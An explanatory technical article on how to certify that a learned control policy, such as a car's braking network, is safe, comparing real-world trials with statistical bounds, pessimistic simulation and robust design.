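# Certifying that a learned control policy is safe by real trials, pessimistic simulation or robust design

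## What a safety certificate for a learned controller says

A control policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes next. Cruise control is a simple example. Policies that keep a drone level or a walking robot upright are harder to write, and engineers long derived such rules from equations describing the machine. Many newer policies are learned from data. A training program adjusts a neural network over many attempts until the network does the task well. The largest of these networks have millions or billions of parameters, generally too many for a mathematical proof about the network itself, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020).

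A safety certificate is an exact statement about how a learned control policy will behave, together with the proof or data that support it. Engineers can get one in three main ways. They can run the finished policy in the real world and count how often it stays safe, run it many times in a simulator built to err on the side of predicting failure, or design the controller to be safe under every model of the machine that is consistent with the data. All three methods need some real data, but "safe" does not always mean the same thing in the certificates they produce.

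### The braking example

A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) starts to brake 12 m from an obstacle. If it slows at a constant rate a, it stops after 100/(2a) metres (the speed squared over twice the deceleration), so it stops in time if a is at least about 4.17 m/s². The policy is a neural network that reads the car's sensors and decides how hard to press the brakes. The deceleration also depends on the road surface, the tyres and the load, so a varies from run to run, and nobody knows its distribution. The example leaves out the distance the car covers before the brakes engage, which road engineers count separately. TxDOT's *4.11.1 Stopping Sight Distance*, design guidance for Texas roads, adds a "brake reaction distance" to the braking distance.

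A rollout is one complete run of the policy, in reality or in simulation. Here it lasts from when the brakes engage until the car stops or hits something. A disturbance is anything other than the policy's actions that affects the rollout, such as a patch of wet leaves. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes the next state of the system as f(x, u, w), where x is the current state, u is the policy's action and w is the disturbance.

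The safety requirement is the condition that a run must not break. Corso and colleagues describe a safety property as the claim that a certain "bad event" will not occur. They note that it generally concerns both the machine and its surroundings, since avoiding pedestrians depends partly on what the pedestrians do. In the example, the bad event is contact with the obstacle.

The safety probability p is the chance that one run, in conditions drawn from a stated distribution, ends without breaking the safety requirement. For the braking car, p is the probability that a is at least 4.17 m/s².

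The definition specifies "a stated distribution" because a value of p means little without one, as figures for human drivers show. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, reported how hard people braked in crash and near-crash events during a large study of everyday driving. In urban and low-speed settings the 10th percentile was 15.0 ft/s², or about 4.6 m/s², so at least nine in ten of those drivers braked hard enough to pass the example's test, and p was at least 0.9. In rural and high-speed settings the 10th percentile was 11.8 ft/s², or about 3.6 m/s², so at most nine in ten passed the same test, and p was at most 0.9.

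The list of conditions is longer for a robot arm. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) mentions the objects, tasks, lighting, background and table texture. The stated range of conditions is often called the operational design domain. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies whose inner workings the tester cannot see, ties its certificates to such a domain and requires the guarantees to hold for all of the domain's noise settings at once.

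### What ε and δ mean

Nobody can observe p directly, because any test consists of finitely many runs. But a tester can get a lower bound, and the statement is then that p is at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The ε is the upper bound on the probability that a future stop ends in a collision. If the certificate is true, 10,000 future stops will result in at most 100 collisions on average.

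δ limits the chance that lucky test data will certify a policy that doesn't deserve it. Suppose the tester follows a fixed rule of running the car 299 times and certifying p ≥ 0.99 if no run ends in a collision. (The number 299 is used because 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05.) A policy whose true p is 0.98 should fail, but its chance of getting through 299 runs without a collision is 0.98 to the power 299, or about 0.0024. If 10,000 teams each tested this policy independently, about 24 would see no collisions and certify it, even though it hits the obstacle once in fifty stops on average. For a policy with p just below 0.99, the chance of a wrong certificate rises to almost 0.05, which is as high as it gets under this rule.

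Confidence is how often the procedure would yield a true bound if the data were drawn repeatedly. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) state that their bounds may be wrong a proportion δ of the time, where the user chooses δ.

δ limits the chance that a policy that isn't safe enough gets certified. At 95% confidence that chance is at most 5%, but this does not mean that a particular certified car has a 95% chance of being safe enough. If a workshop submits only bad policies, the rule rejects nearly all of them, but every certificate the workshop does obtain is false. Calculating the probability that a certified policy is safe also requires knowing how good the submitted policies were to begin with. The calculation of δ assumes that the test runs and the future runs come from the same distribution. If they don't,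 for example because the test track is drier than the street, the 95% figure no longer applies. This problem is called distribution shift.

The bound also applies only to p, the success rate averaged over all conditions. If one stop in ten happens on a wet road, and the policy always succeeds on dry roads but only nine times in ten on wet ones, then p is 0.99. In a rainy town, where more stops happen on wet roads, the success rate would be lower.

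Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by separating the draw of the conditions from the draw of the run. In their small demonstration, a simulated agent has to survive five steps along a track and slips off at each step with probability s. Its chance of success is (1 − s)⁵, which is about 0.90 for s = 0.02 and 0.59 for s = 0.1. The value of s varies between tasks, and the user sets a success rate B that counts as good enough. The certificate then bounds the share of new tasks on which the policy reaches B. They computed this bound at 99% confidence from 250 sampled tasks, with 1,000 rollouts on each. The certificate has the form given above, with ε and δ in their usual places, but "safe" now means that the policy's success rate on a task is at least B.

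### Safe for every disturbance in a set

A worst-case certificate guarantees that the policy meets the safety requirement for every disturbance in the set W, and it has no ε. Brunke and colleagues rank this as the strongest kind of guarantee, above one that holds with a given probability and well above training that only penalises violations.

A worst-case certificate for the braking car states that the car is safe whenever a is at least 4.2 m/s². The proof is one line of arithmetic, and the hard part is establishing whether the real a stays in that range. The certificate doesn't cover a run at 4.0, whereas a bound on p accounts for all days, including slippery ones, weighted by how often they occur. A worst-case certificate for W also gives a bound on p if we know how often the disturbances fall inside W. If they do so in 97% of runs, p is at least 0.97, and if they always do, p is 1.

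If W is large enough to include everything, no policy passes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by traffic, which can do nothing to ensure that none of its neighbours will crash into it. The paper proposes a narrower guarantee, that the car never causes an accident and that it compensates for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The boundary of W then depends on what counts as "reasonable". *Data-driven Safe Control of Linear Systems Under Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties* (2022) describes a similar difficulty with noise, where guarding against the worst case may be infeasible if the range of the noise is infinite, very large or unknown.

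### Randomness, ignorance and pessimism

The deceleration a is uncertain in two ways, and the three routes treat them differently. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) explains the distinction with a car. If the same force is applied to the car repeatedly, it will not reach exactly the same speed each time. More measurements will describe this randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) better but will not remove it. The car's mass may also be uncertain, for example if it is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass has a single true value, so this uncertainty is a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and weighing the car would remove it.

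In the braking example, that car's brakes deliver a steady 4,300 newtons. If it weighs 950 kg, it slows at 4.53 m/s² and stops after about 11.0 m. At 1,050 kg it slows at 4.10 m/s², needs 12.2 m and hits the obstacle. The car stops in time if its mass is below 1,032 kg, which is true of 82% of the interval. Badings and colleagues would object to calling this an 82% chance of stopping in time, because nothing justifies treating the mass as random without further information on which masses are likely. They allow for the Bayesian alternative, which assigns probabilities to the masses when that information is available, but an interval alone does not provide it.

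The alternative is to keep the whole interval. An uncertainty set is the collection of models or disturbances that the available data and knowledge do not rule out. Its members can be probabilistic, so the set can represent both randomness and ignorance. The earlier policy always succeeds on dry roads and succeeds nine times in ten on wet ones. If the records show only that between 5% and 20% of stops happen on wet roads, each share in that range is one model and gives one value of p, from 0.995 down to 0.98.

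A pessimistic certificate replaces p with the minimum of p(M) over all models M in the uncertainty set, which is the value under the model where the policy is least safe. Here that is 0.98. Only the unknown share of wet days is set to its worst value. The rain stays random, and the policy fails on some wet days and succeeds on most. The literature on robust Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, presents the minimum as a game. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes an opponent called "nature" who chooses the transition probabilities from the uncertainty set to hurt the agent as much as the set permits.

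The worst case depends on all the probability ranges together, because the probabilities must sum to 1. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The worst case for reaching the first state is 0.6, because any lower probability would push the second above its limit of 0.4.

A set of models estimated from data may not contain the real system, so a worst-case guarantee over the set applies to the real system only with some probability. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a learned policy acts only while the total expected penalty for unsafe behaviour stays under a limit in the worst model of a calibrated set. Otherwise, a cautious fallback policy takes control. The guarantee for the real system holds with probability 1 − δ.

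### Where the real data enter

To certify a policy by real trials, engineers freeze the trained network and then record each test run as a 1 if the car stops in time and a 0 if it does not. They need no model of the brakes or the road, but they lose some information, since a stop after 7 m and a stop after 11.9 m both count as a 1. In the basic version of the method, the runs that trained the policy cannot also test it. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which holding back more data for testing tightens the bound but leaves less for training. The paper's own technique avoids the split by computing the bound from the same data that trained the policy.

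In pessimistic simulation, the data are measurements of the world, which engineers use to build a simulator. They record how quickly the car slows at a given brake pressure on various surfaces and fit a nominal model, the best single guess at how the system behaves. Then they widen the model toward failure by as much as the measurements leave open. If the measurements determine the deceleration to within 0.3 m/s², the simulator can subtract 0.3 from every value it draws and count a run as safe only when the result is at least 4.17. The engineers can then run the policy a million times with little effort and analyze the results with the same statistics they would use for real runs. Vincent and colleagues use the same bound for simulated and physical rollouts. Their basic result assumes that the simulator matches reality exactly, but they also derive looser bounds that tolerate a stated amount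 of mismatch. Measurements can also lead to a bound on p without any rollouts. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, take the function f as known, collect a finite sample of disturbances, and search for a mathematical function whose values show that the system stays within its safe region. The certificate again has the form "at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − δ", where the confidence is over the sampled disturbances.

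In robust design, the data determine an uncertainty set before the controller is designed. A robust controller is one that meets the safety requirement for every member of that set. Suppose the measurements rule out any deceleration below 3.6 m/s² under full braking. The car might then need 13.9 m to stop from 10 m/s, so no way of pressing the pedal can guarantee a stop within 12 m. The designer has to change something earlier in the run, for instance by having the controller approach at no more than 9.2 m/s or start braking 14 m out. The guarantee applies to the real car if the car's actual behaviour lies inside the set. This condition, called containment, is harder to secure over many steps than over one. The set does not have to cover the randomness as well. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) designs controllers that are robust to unknown parameters (a car's mass would be one) but still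 treats the noise as random.

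## Estimating safety from real trials

Real trials require no model of the car and no access to the network's weights, so the calculation is the same whether the network has a thousand parameters or ten billion. Worn tyres and sensor glitches affect the result as often as they occur in the test conditions, even if nobody thought to model them. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) call hardware tests the gold standard for evaluating robots, though slow and expensive. They point out that the distribution of a single number, the score of a run, captures all the complexity of the task, the machine and the policy. When runs are scored only as safe or unsafe, the only unknown in that distribution is p.

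### From safe runs to a bound

If the car makes N independent stops, each safe with probability p, the chance that it hits nothing is p^N. This is below δ when p is below δ^(1/N). So a tester who claims that p is at least δ^(1/N) only if all N stops are safe makes a false claim with probability less than δ, whatever p is.

At 95% confidence, 20 clean stops give a lower bound of 86% on the probability of success, 299 give 99% and 2,995 give 99.9%. The upper bound on the failure probability is roughly 3/N after N clean trials, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the failure bound at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Snyder and colleagues report that evaluations of robot manipulation often stop at 10 to 60 trials. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than tightening the bound. For the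 99% bound, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the number of clean stops from 299 to 459, and a one-in-a-million chance of error requires 1,375.

A test that tolerates no failures will reject many good policies. A car with p = 0.999 fails a tenth as often as a 99% certificate allows, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one collision in 299 stops. The Clopper–Pearson bound handles any number of failures k. Its upper limit on the failure probability is the ε that solves

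Σ (j = 0 to k) C(N, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(N − j) = δ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N trials fail. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if each trial fails with probability ε. For k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − ε)^N = δ, which is the zero-failure bound again.

In the braking example, a tester needs 299 stops to certify 99% if the plan allows no collisions, 473 if it allows one, and 628 if it allows two. The extra stops make a safe car more likely to pass, and the car with p = 0.999 passes the 473-stop test 92% of the time. If the tester had planned only 299 stops and one of them ended in a collision, the bound would be 98.4%.

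The textbook confidence interval, which treats the observed success rate as normally distributed, fails badly when every trial succeeds. After five successful stops in five trials, its standard error is zero, so its lower bound on the success rate is 100%. *CORE-RL* uses the Clopper–Pearson interval because such approximations are unreliable when the true success rate is close to 0 or 1, and a safe policy's rate should be close to 1.

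Slightly tighter bounds exist. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) computes a lower bound that underestimates the true success rate by as little as possible, whatever that rate is. *Physical AI* describes a bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. For 38 successes in 50 trials, this bound is about 64%, but the exact value depends on the random number. Two testers with the same results could therefore issue different certificates, which may be hard to explain to a regulator.

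### Three assumptions behind the number

The derivation multiplied p by itself N times, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose the policy always stops on dry days and always fails on wet ones, and one day in ten is wet. Then p is 0.9. A tester who makes all 299 stops in one day has a 90% chance of picking a dry day, seeing no collisions and wrongly certifying that p is at least 99%. The nominal risk of a false certificate was 5%. Spreading the stops over 13 days, 23 a day, still leaves a 25% risk, because the effective sample is only 13 days. Certifying even 90% takes 29 dry days.

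Real tests have many such links between runs, including the shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation that *Physical AI* mentions. *CORE-RL* draws a new starting state and new noise for every episode, which is easy in a simulator but laborious on a road.

Bayesian assessors, who start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it, can also be misled by assuming that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear plant's protection system and found that this assumption can make the conclusions extremely optimistic. They instead build doubt about independence into the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines cases in which, with such a prior, a growing record without failures eventually lowers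 confidence in the software. A plausible explanation is that a very long clean record also fits the hypothesis that the tests are all repeating one another. The effect disappears if the assessor gives some prior probability to the software having no faults.

The second assumption is that the policy stays the same throughout the test. If engineers retrain the network after a collision at stop 150 and continue the same count, the final tally describes a mixture of two policies, only one of which will go on the road. Restarting the count is better, although every restart is another chance to pass by luck. California's new rules for automated vehicles address the problem roughly. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), any of seven specified changes requires a manufacturer to seek a permit modification, which triggers additional test mileage.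 Discarding all the old evidence after a small update seems wasteful. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) keeps some of it by using prior knowledge about how the failure rates before and after a change are related, so the result depends on that knowledge being right.

The third assumption is that there is no distribution shift between test and use. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested one robot policy for wiping up a spill on two sets of starting conditions. One set had a white towel and a short blue mug, like the training data, and the other had a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. The policy succeeded in 80% of trials on the first set and 28% on the second, a drop that no number of trials on the first set would have revealed.

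If the tester can limit the shift between test and use, a weaker bound still holds. When no event's probability differs by more than τ between the two, p falls by at most τ. With τ = 0.05, a 99% certificate still guarantees 94%. The trials do not supply τ, so it would have to come from another source.

### Choosing the best policy and stopping early

Training usually produces many candidates, such as snapshots of the network at different stages. Suppose a team tests 20 of them, each for 299 stops, and certifies any that has no collisions. If every candidate's p is just below 0.99, each has almost a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the team then picks a candidate that passed and quotes a 95% bound based only on its trials, the bound doesn't account for the 19 other chances to pass by luck.

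The standard correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates, m. The chance that any of the m bounds is false is then at most m · δ/m = δ, so the bound for the winner is valid no matter how the team picked it. For 20 candidates, the number of clean stops needed for 99% rises from 299 to 597 per candidate. Doubling m to 40 adds only 69 more, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of m.

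A team can also choose the best policy on one batch of trials and certify it on a fresh batch, which needs only the usual 299 trials. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) combines the two ideas. It screens policies that share different amounts of information between robots, then tests those that pass on new scenarios, using Clopper–Pearson bounds that hold for all of them simultaneously.

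Retrained versions count as candidates too. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the i-th attempt can use an error allowance of δ/(i(i + 1)), since these allowances never add up to more than δ. The tenth attempt then needs 766 clean stops for a 99% certificate.

Peeking at the results has a similar effect. Suppose a tester plans 299 stops, has one collision, and continues to 473 because the table allows one collision there. Each plan has a 5% error rate on its own. For a policy with p at 0.99, the combined procedure leads to certification 7.6% of the time, and a further extension to 628 stops with two collisions allowed raises this to 9.3%. A tester willing to extend the test indefinitely would eventually certify almost any policy just below the threshold.

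One fix is to plan the looks at the data in advance and split δ between them. With 2.5% for each of two looks, the tester certifies the policy after 368 stops without a collision. Otherwise, the tester continues to 555 stops in total and certifies the policy if there has been at most one collision.

A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every run. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 (about 1.009) after each safe stop and by 0.1 after each collision. If p is 0.99 or less, the expected score never rises, so by Ville's inequality the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore certify 99% once the score reaches 20, which takes 332 runs with no collisions or 587 runs with one. The fixed plans needed 299 and 473 runs. The sequential test needs more because it lets the tester stop or continue at any time.

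Recent work on robots uses sequential tests mostly to compare policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues introduced STEP, which compares the success rates of two policies and computes in advance which tallies justify stopping. In their simulations, repeatedly running an ordinary fixed-size test exceeded the permitted error rate, while STEP stayed within it. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. On a towel-folding task, where one policy succeeded 56% of the time and the other 92%, STEP reached a decision after 19 to 23 of the 50 trials run for each policy, depending on its settings. On another task, where the gaps were eight or nine percentage points, no method could reach a decision with 100 trials of each policy. This is consistent with the calculation in *Physical AI* that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

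*Beyond Binary Success* extends the idea to partial credit. Its method, N-SCORE, multiplies a running score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of trials. Here r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' marks between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake chosen before seeing them. The threshold works as in the braking test. On five manipulation tasks with real robots, the fixed-size plan required 500 trials, while STEP used 376 based on success or failure alone and N-SCORE used 286 with credit for completed subtasks.

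Tests that give partial credit for each trial compare average scores, so they can favor a less safe policy. A car that usually stops after 7 m but hits the obstacle once in fifty runs can have a better average than one that always stops after 11 m.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of policies (20 policies make 190 pairs), so dividing δ equally among them takes many trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) passes the error allowance of each settled comparison on to the unsettled ones and directs new trials to the policies that need them. On four policies from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced robot benchmark, this took about half the trials of an equal division. The benchmark's own leaderboard method gave a complete ranking from limited data, but it ranked one policy above the policy that AnyRank, using all the data, placed first at 90% confidence. None of these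 methods bounds p. The best of 20 braking policies may still crash once in ten stops, so it needs its own certificate.

### Training and certifying on the same data

Holding back test data hurts most when data are scarce. Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan and colleagues apply to control, avoids holding data back by tracking how much data the policy needed. It takes N independent recorded conditions, any learning algorithm, and a measure of how badly a policy handles a given condition. For the braking car, the conditions might be 1,000 recorded combinations of road surface, load and tyre state, and the measure could be how far past the 12 m mark the car stops.

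1. Start with some initial policy and an empty training set T.
2. Check the current policy on every condition outside T. If it handles all of them safely, stop.
3. Otherwise, move the worst-handled condition into T.
4. Retrain the policy on T alone and return to step 2.

The certificate depends only on N, δ and the final size of T, written k. The upper bound on the failure probability is the ε that solves

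N · ε · P(exactly k failures) = δ · P(more than k failures),

where both probabilities refer to N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. (The code in the paper's appendix solves the equation in this form.) If the braking policy needed 10 of its 1,000 conditions, the bound at 95% confidence is about 2.2%, so p is at least 97.8%.

The N − k unused conditions can count as evidence about the final policy's safety, even though the procedure has already looked at them, because that policy depends only on T. If rerun on any part of the data that includes T, the procedure would pick the same conditions in the same order and stop at the same policy. A new condition that this policy mishandles would have changed the selection, so the failure probability is no greater than the chance that a new condition changes the selection. If new conditions often did so, it would be very unlikely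 that all N − k unused ones had left it unchanged.

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) proved in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* that the rerun property alone is not enough to improve this formula. They constructed a case, with data drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, in which the chance that the bound is false comes arbitrarily close to δ. The bound may still be loose on a particular problem.

An ordinary test set sometimes gives a tighter bound than Pick-to-Learn. If the initial policy handles all 299 conditions and T stays empty, Pick-to-Learn's formula bounds the failure rate at 1.5%, while an ordinary test bounds it at 1.0%. With 1,000 conditions, a team could train on half, test on the other half and, if no failures occurred, certify a 99.4% success rate, compared with 97.8% for Pick-to-Learn. Pick-to-Learn helps when training on the withheld half would make the policy noticeably better,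 or when a policy trained on only half the data would fail some of its tests.

Conformal prediction also holds back data, but uses them to set a threshold. The designer scores each withheld point by how badly the design handles it, sorts the scores, and picks one as the threshold. A binomial calculation like Clopper–Pearson then bounds the chance that a new point's score exceeds it. Paccagnan and colleagues compared conformal prediction and a test set with Pick-to-Learn on a reachability problem, where the task is to draw a region that will contain a system's final state with high probability. For the same guarantee, a smaller region is more useful. The system was an oscillator with an uncertain starting point, and each method used 2,000 simulated final states. Pick-to-Learn certified, at 99% confidence, that a new final state would fall outside its region at most 3.4% of the time on average.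 For matching certificates, the median area was 0.362 for Pick-to-Learn, 0.410 for conformal prediction and 0.406 for the test set. If anything, the comparison favoured conformal prediction and the test set, because each was allowed the best of nine ways to split the data without a correction for that choice.

PAC-Bayes needs no split, but it certifies a probability distribution over policies. The designer fixes a prior distribution before seeing the data and then chooses a second distribution that does well on them. In a common version, the bound on the failure rate is the observed rate plus

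√((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)),

where KL measures how far the second distribution has moved from the prior. A poor prior therefore makes the bound loose. The test problem was a linear system with one state variable and a policy with two adjustable numbers, and a failure meant that the cost over a short run exceeded a fixed limit. With 128 recorded noise sequences, the average failure bound was 0.294 for Pick-to-Learn and 0.353 for PAC-Bayes (in a variant that certifies a single policy drawn from the distribution). The actual failure rates were 0.164 and 0.179. Pick-to-Learn wins on both counts, though its bound is still nearly twice the true rate.

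All of the paper's experiments are numerical, including one with a simulated drone. This matters because step 2 checks each new policy on old conditions. For the oscillator, this only requires checking whether a stored point lies inside a region. For the braking car, the tester must work out whether the new policy would have stopped on a road recorded last month, which requires either a model of the car or a way to recreate the road. Ordinary trials of a finished policy need neither. The certificate also assumes that the N conditions are independent draws, so the basic theorem does not cover a learner that chooses which data to collect. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to adapt the method to that case.

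Designers can try several learning algorithms and keep the best result, provided they multiply δ by the number of attempts. Paccagnan and colleagues consider this a minor drawback because the bound depends only logarithmically on δ.

### When a failed trial does harm

A drawback of real trials is that testers learn a policy is unsafe when it crashes. The zero-failure test limits the damage somewhat, since the tester can stop at the first collision and each rejected version causes at most one, but even one is unacceptable for a car near pedestrians.

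Sometimes the tester can make failure harmless without changing the test. For the braking car, the tester can use a foam block as the obstacle, and the bound still holds in full as long as the network brakes for foam as it would for a real obstacle.

The usual response in road testing is to proceed in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for commercial deployment, with a minimum mileage at each testing stage. Each stage bounds p only for its own conditions. If the braking car begins at 5 m/s, it needs a deceleration of only 1.04 m/s² to stop within 12 m. On a surface that allows 3 m/s², it stops after 4.2 m and passes, but at 10 m/s on the same surface it would need 16.7 m and fail. Clean stops at 5 m/s are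 a reason to think that the 10 m/s stage is worth the risk, but even 299 of them do not bound p at 10 m/s, so the count for that stage starts from zero.

Staging can also shorten the period a certificate has to cover. If p is at least 0.99, the next ten stops will all be safe with probability at least 0.90, which may be enough to justify making them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a scheme of this kind by Bishop and colleagues. It bases each step of a deployment on a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over a limited future period, and the predictions improve as safe experience accumulates.

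When a human can take over during trials, the results reflect the operator's skill as well as the policy's, so counting assisted runs as safe does not show that the policy is safe on its own. In one training run reported in *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn on real hardware, the operator eventually intervened in 85% to 96% of episodes. The success rate rose to 95% with this help, but the policy alone ended at 2%.

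The cautious solution is to count every takeover as a failure. If a run ends safely without a takeover, the policy would also have completed it alone, assuming the human's presence changed nothing else. The share of such runs is therefore at most p, so a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that share is also a valid lower bound on p. However, this method underrates good policies when nervous drivers take over needlessly. If the driver does so in 5% of runs, more testing will not raise the bound above 95%.

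Automatic safeguards have the same effect. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests robot arms with little supervision, confines the arm to a safe workspace so that poor policies cannot damage the equipment. The success rate therefore measures the policy and the boundary together, and it applies in deployment only if the boundary stays in place.

Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after a takeover does not show that the takeover was necessary. To avoid counting needless takeovers against the policy, the tester has to use the data logged before each one to estimate what would have happened without it, including how other road users might have reacted. This requires a model of the car and its surroundings, so the certificate's reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is.

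## Running a pessimistic simulator many times

Simulated collisions hurt no one, so testers can start at full speed and keep going after a collision. Simulation also makes many more runs practical. A million stops without a collision give a lower bound of 99.9997%, at 95% confidence, on the probability of stopping safely. On a test track, at one stop every five minutes, the same million stops would take nine and a half years. Vincent and colleagues note that their rollout bounds hold however complex the simulator is, even if it is a learned model.

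The million runs bound the probability that the policy is safe in the simulator, p_sim, but the certificate has to bound the real probability, p. If the simulator never makes the policy look safer than it is, p_sim is at most p, so any lower bound on p_sim is also a lower bound on p. A crude simulator can therefore produce a valid certificate. If the car crashes in 1% of simulated runs and 0.1% of real ones, enough simulated runs will certify that it is safe in nearly 99% of real runs, when the true figure is 99.9%. The engineers only have to make sure that any errors in the simulator overstate the risk of failure, which can be much easier than modelling tyres accurately.

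### What makes a simulator pessimistic

A simulator is pessimistic for a policy if p_sim ≤ p for that policy, and pessimistic for a class of policies if this holds for every policy in it.

The one-policy version is enough to certify a finished network. The class version matters when engineers also use the simulator to train the network or to choose between candidates. Training searches for policies that do well in the simulator, and a policy can do well there because of a mistake in it. For example, a simulator might set grip 10% below the measured value but leave out wheel locking. It would be pessimistic for a policy that presses the brake pedal gradually. But training for short stops would favour stamping on the pedal, because the simulated car would then slow with 90% of the available grip, while the real car would skid with perhaps 75%.

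A stricter condition is that every run that is safe in the simulator would also be safe in reality under the same conditions. This implies p_sim ≤ p, because each simulated success corresponds to a real one. *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* (Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues, 2016) similarly defines a "cautious" simulator as one that may classify safe policies as unsafe but must never classify an unsafe policy as safe.

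The pessimistic setting for grip depends on the policy, because low grip makes stopping harder and high grip makes tipping over more likely. A tall van with wheels 1.6 m apart and a centre of mass 1 m above the road tips when its sideways acceleration exceeds 0.8 g (half the wheel spacing divided by the height). On a damp road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the van slides before it reaches that acceleration. On a dry road with a coefficient of 0.9, a hard swerve can roll it. Turning down the grip in a simulator therefore makes it pessimistic about stopping distance but optimistic about rollover, so no single grip value is pessimistic for a class that contains both braking and swerving policies.

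Testing both ends of the range helps but may not be enough. A policy that brakes on slippery roads and swerves on grippy ones could pass at both ends and fail in the middle, where it switches from one manoeuvre to the other.

### How two errors add

Two things can make the certificate false. A lucky set of simulated runs can put the calculated bound L above p_sim, which happens with probability at most δ₁. Unrepresentative measurements can lead the engineers to build a simulator that isn't pessimistic, which happens with probability at most δ₂. If neither happens, L ≤ p_sim ≤ p. The chance that at least one happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the certificate holds with confidence at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂.

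More simulated runs reduce only δ₁. If δ₂ is 0.05, 459 clean runs let the tester certify 99% safety with δ₁ = 0.01, for a total confidence of 94%. With 1,375 clean runs, δ₁ falls to one in a million and the total rises to 94.9999%. More runs can't raise it past 95%, because reducing δ₂ requires more measurements of the real car.

If the simulator is optimistic, more runs make a false certificate more likely. Suppose the policy fails in 0.5% of simulated runs and 1% of real ones, and the tester calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence. With 299 runs, the bound falls below the true 1% only if no run fails, which happens 22% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the bound is typically near 0.63% and almost always too low. Vincent and colleagues derive formulas for this loss of confidence and describe it as a trade-off, since a bound that estimates the simulator's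 value more precisely is more sensitive to a mismatch with reality.

### A braking certificate without an obstacle

To certify the braking car, engineers can measure its deceleration on an empty road and simulate only the collision. The trained network controls the brakes, and the obstacle appears only in the sensor data. The engineers repeat the test 299 times, in conditions independently sampled from those the car will meet, and the smallest deceleration they record is 4.4 m/s².

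There is some deceleration that the car falls short of in exactly 1% of stops. The chance that all 299 measurements lie above that value is just under 5%, by the same calculation as for 299 clean stops. So with 95% confidence, at most 1% of future stops will have a deceleration below 4.4.

The simulator then uses a deceleration of 4.4 m/s² in every run, so the car stops in 100/8.8, or about 11.4 m. Any real stop with a higher deceleration is shorter. The engineers certify with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99, without having put an obstacle in the road.

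This simulator does not yet strictly meet the definition of pessimism. Its car always stops in time, so p_sim is 1, but up to 1% of real stops may be worse than the simulated one. The engineers can fix this by counting a random 1% of simulated runs as crashes. More generally, if reality is worse than the simulator in at most a fraction ε₂ of runs, they have to add ε₂ to the simulated failure bound, just as they add δ₂ to δ₁. The braking simulator is so simple that a single run shows what happens at 4.4 m/s², so δ₁ is zero. A policy that reacts to noisy sensors would need many runs.

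This method needs as many measurements as a real trial needs clean stops, but the measurements are more reusable. If the deceleration doesn't depend on the speed, the same data certify 99% for any starting speed up to 10.2 m/s. A bad reading also does less damage. If the lowest deceleration had been 4.1 m/s², the simulated car would have needed 12.2 m and failed. A team that had planned 473 measurements could ignore the lowest and use the second lowest with the same guarantee. The data do not carry over to a retrained network that presses the pedal differently, because they describe the car and the policy together.

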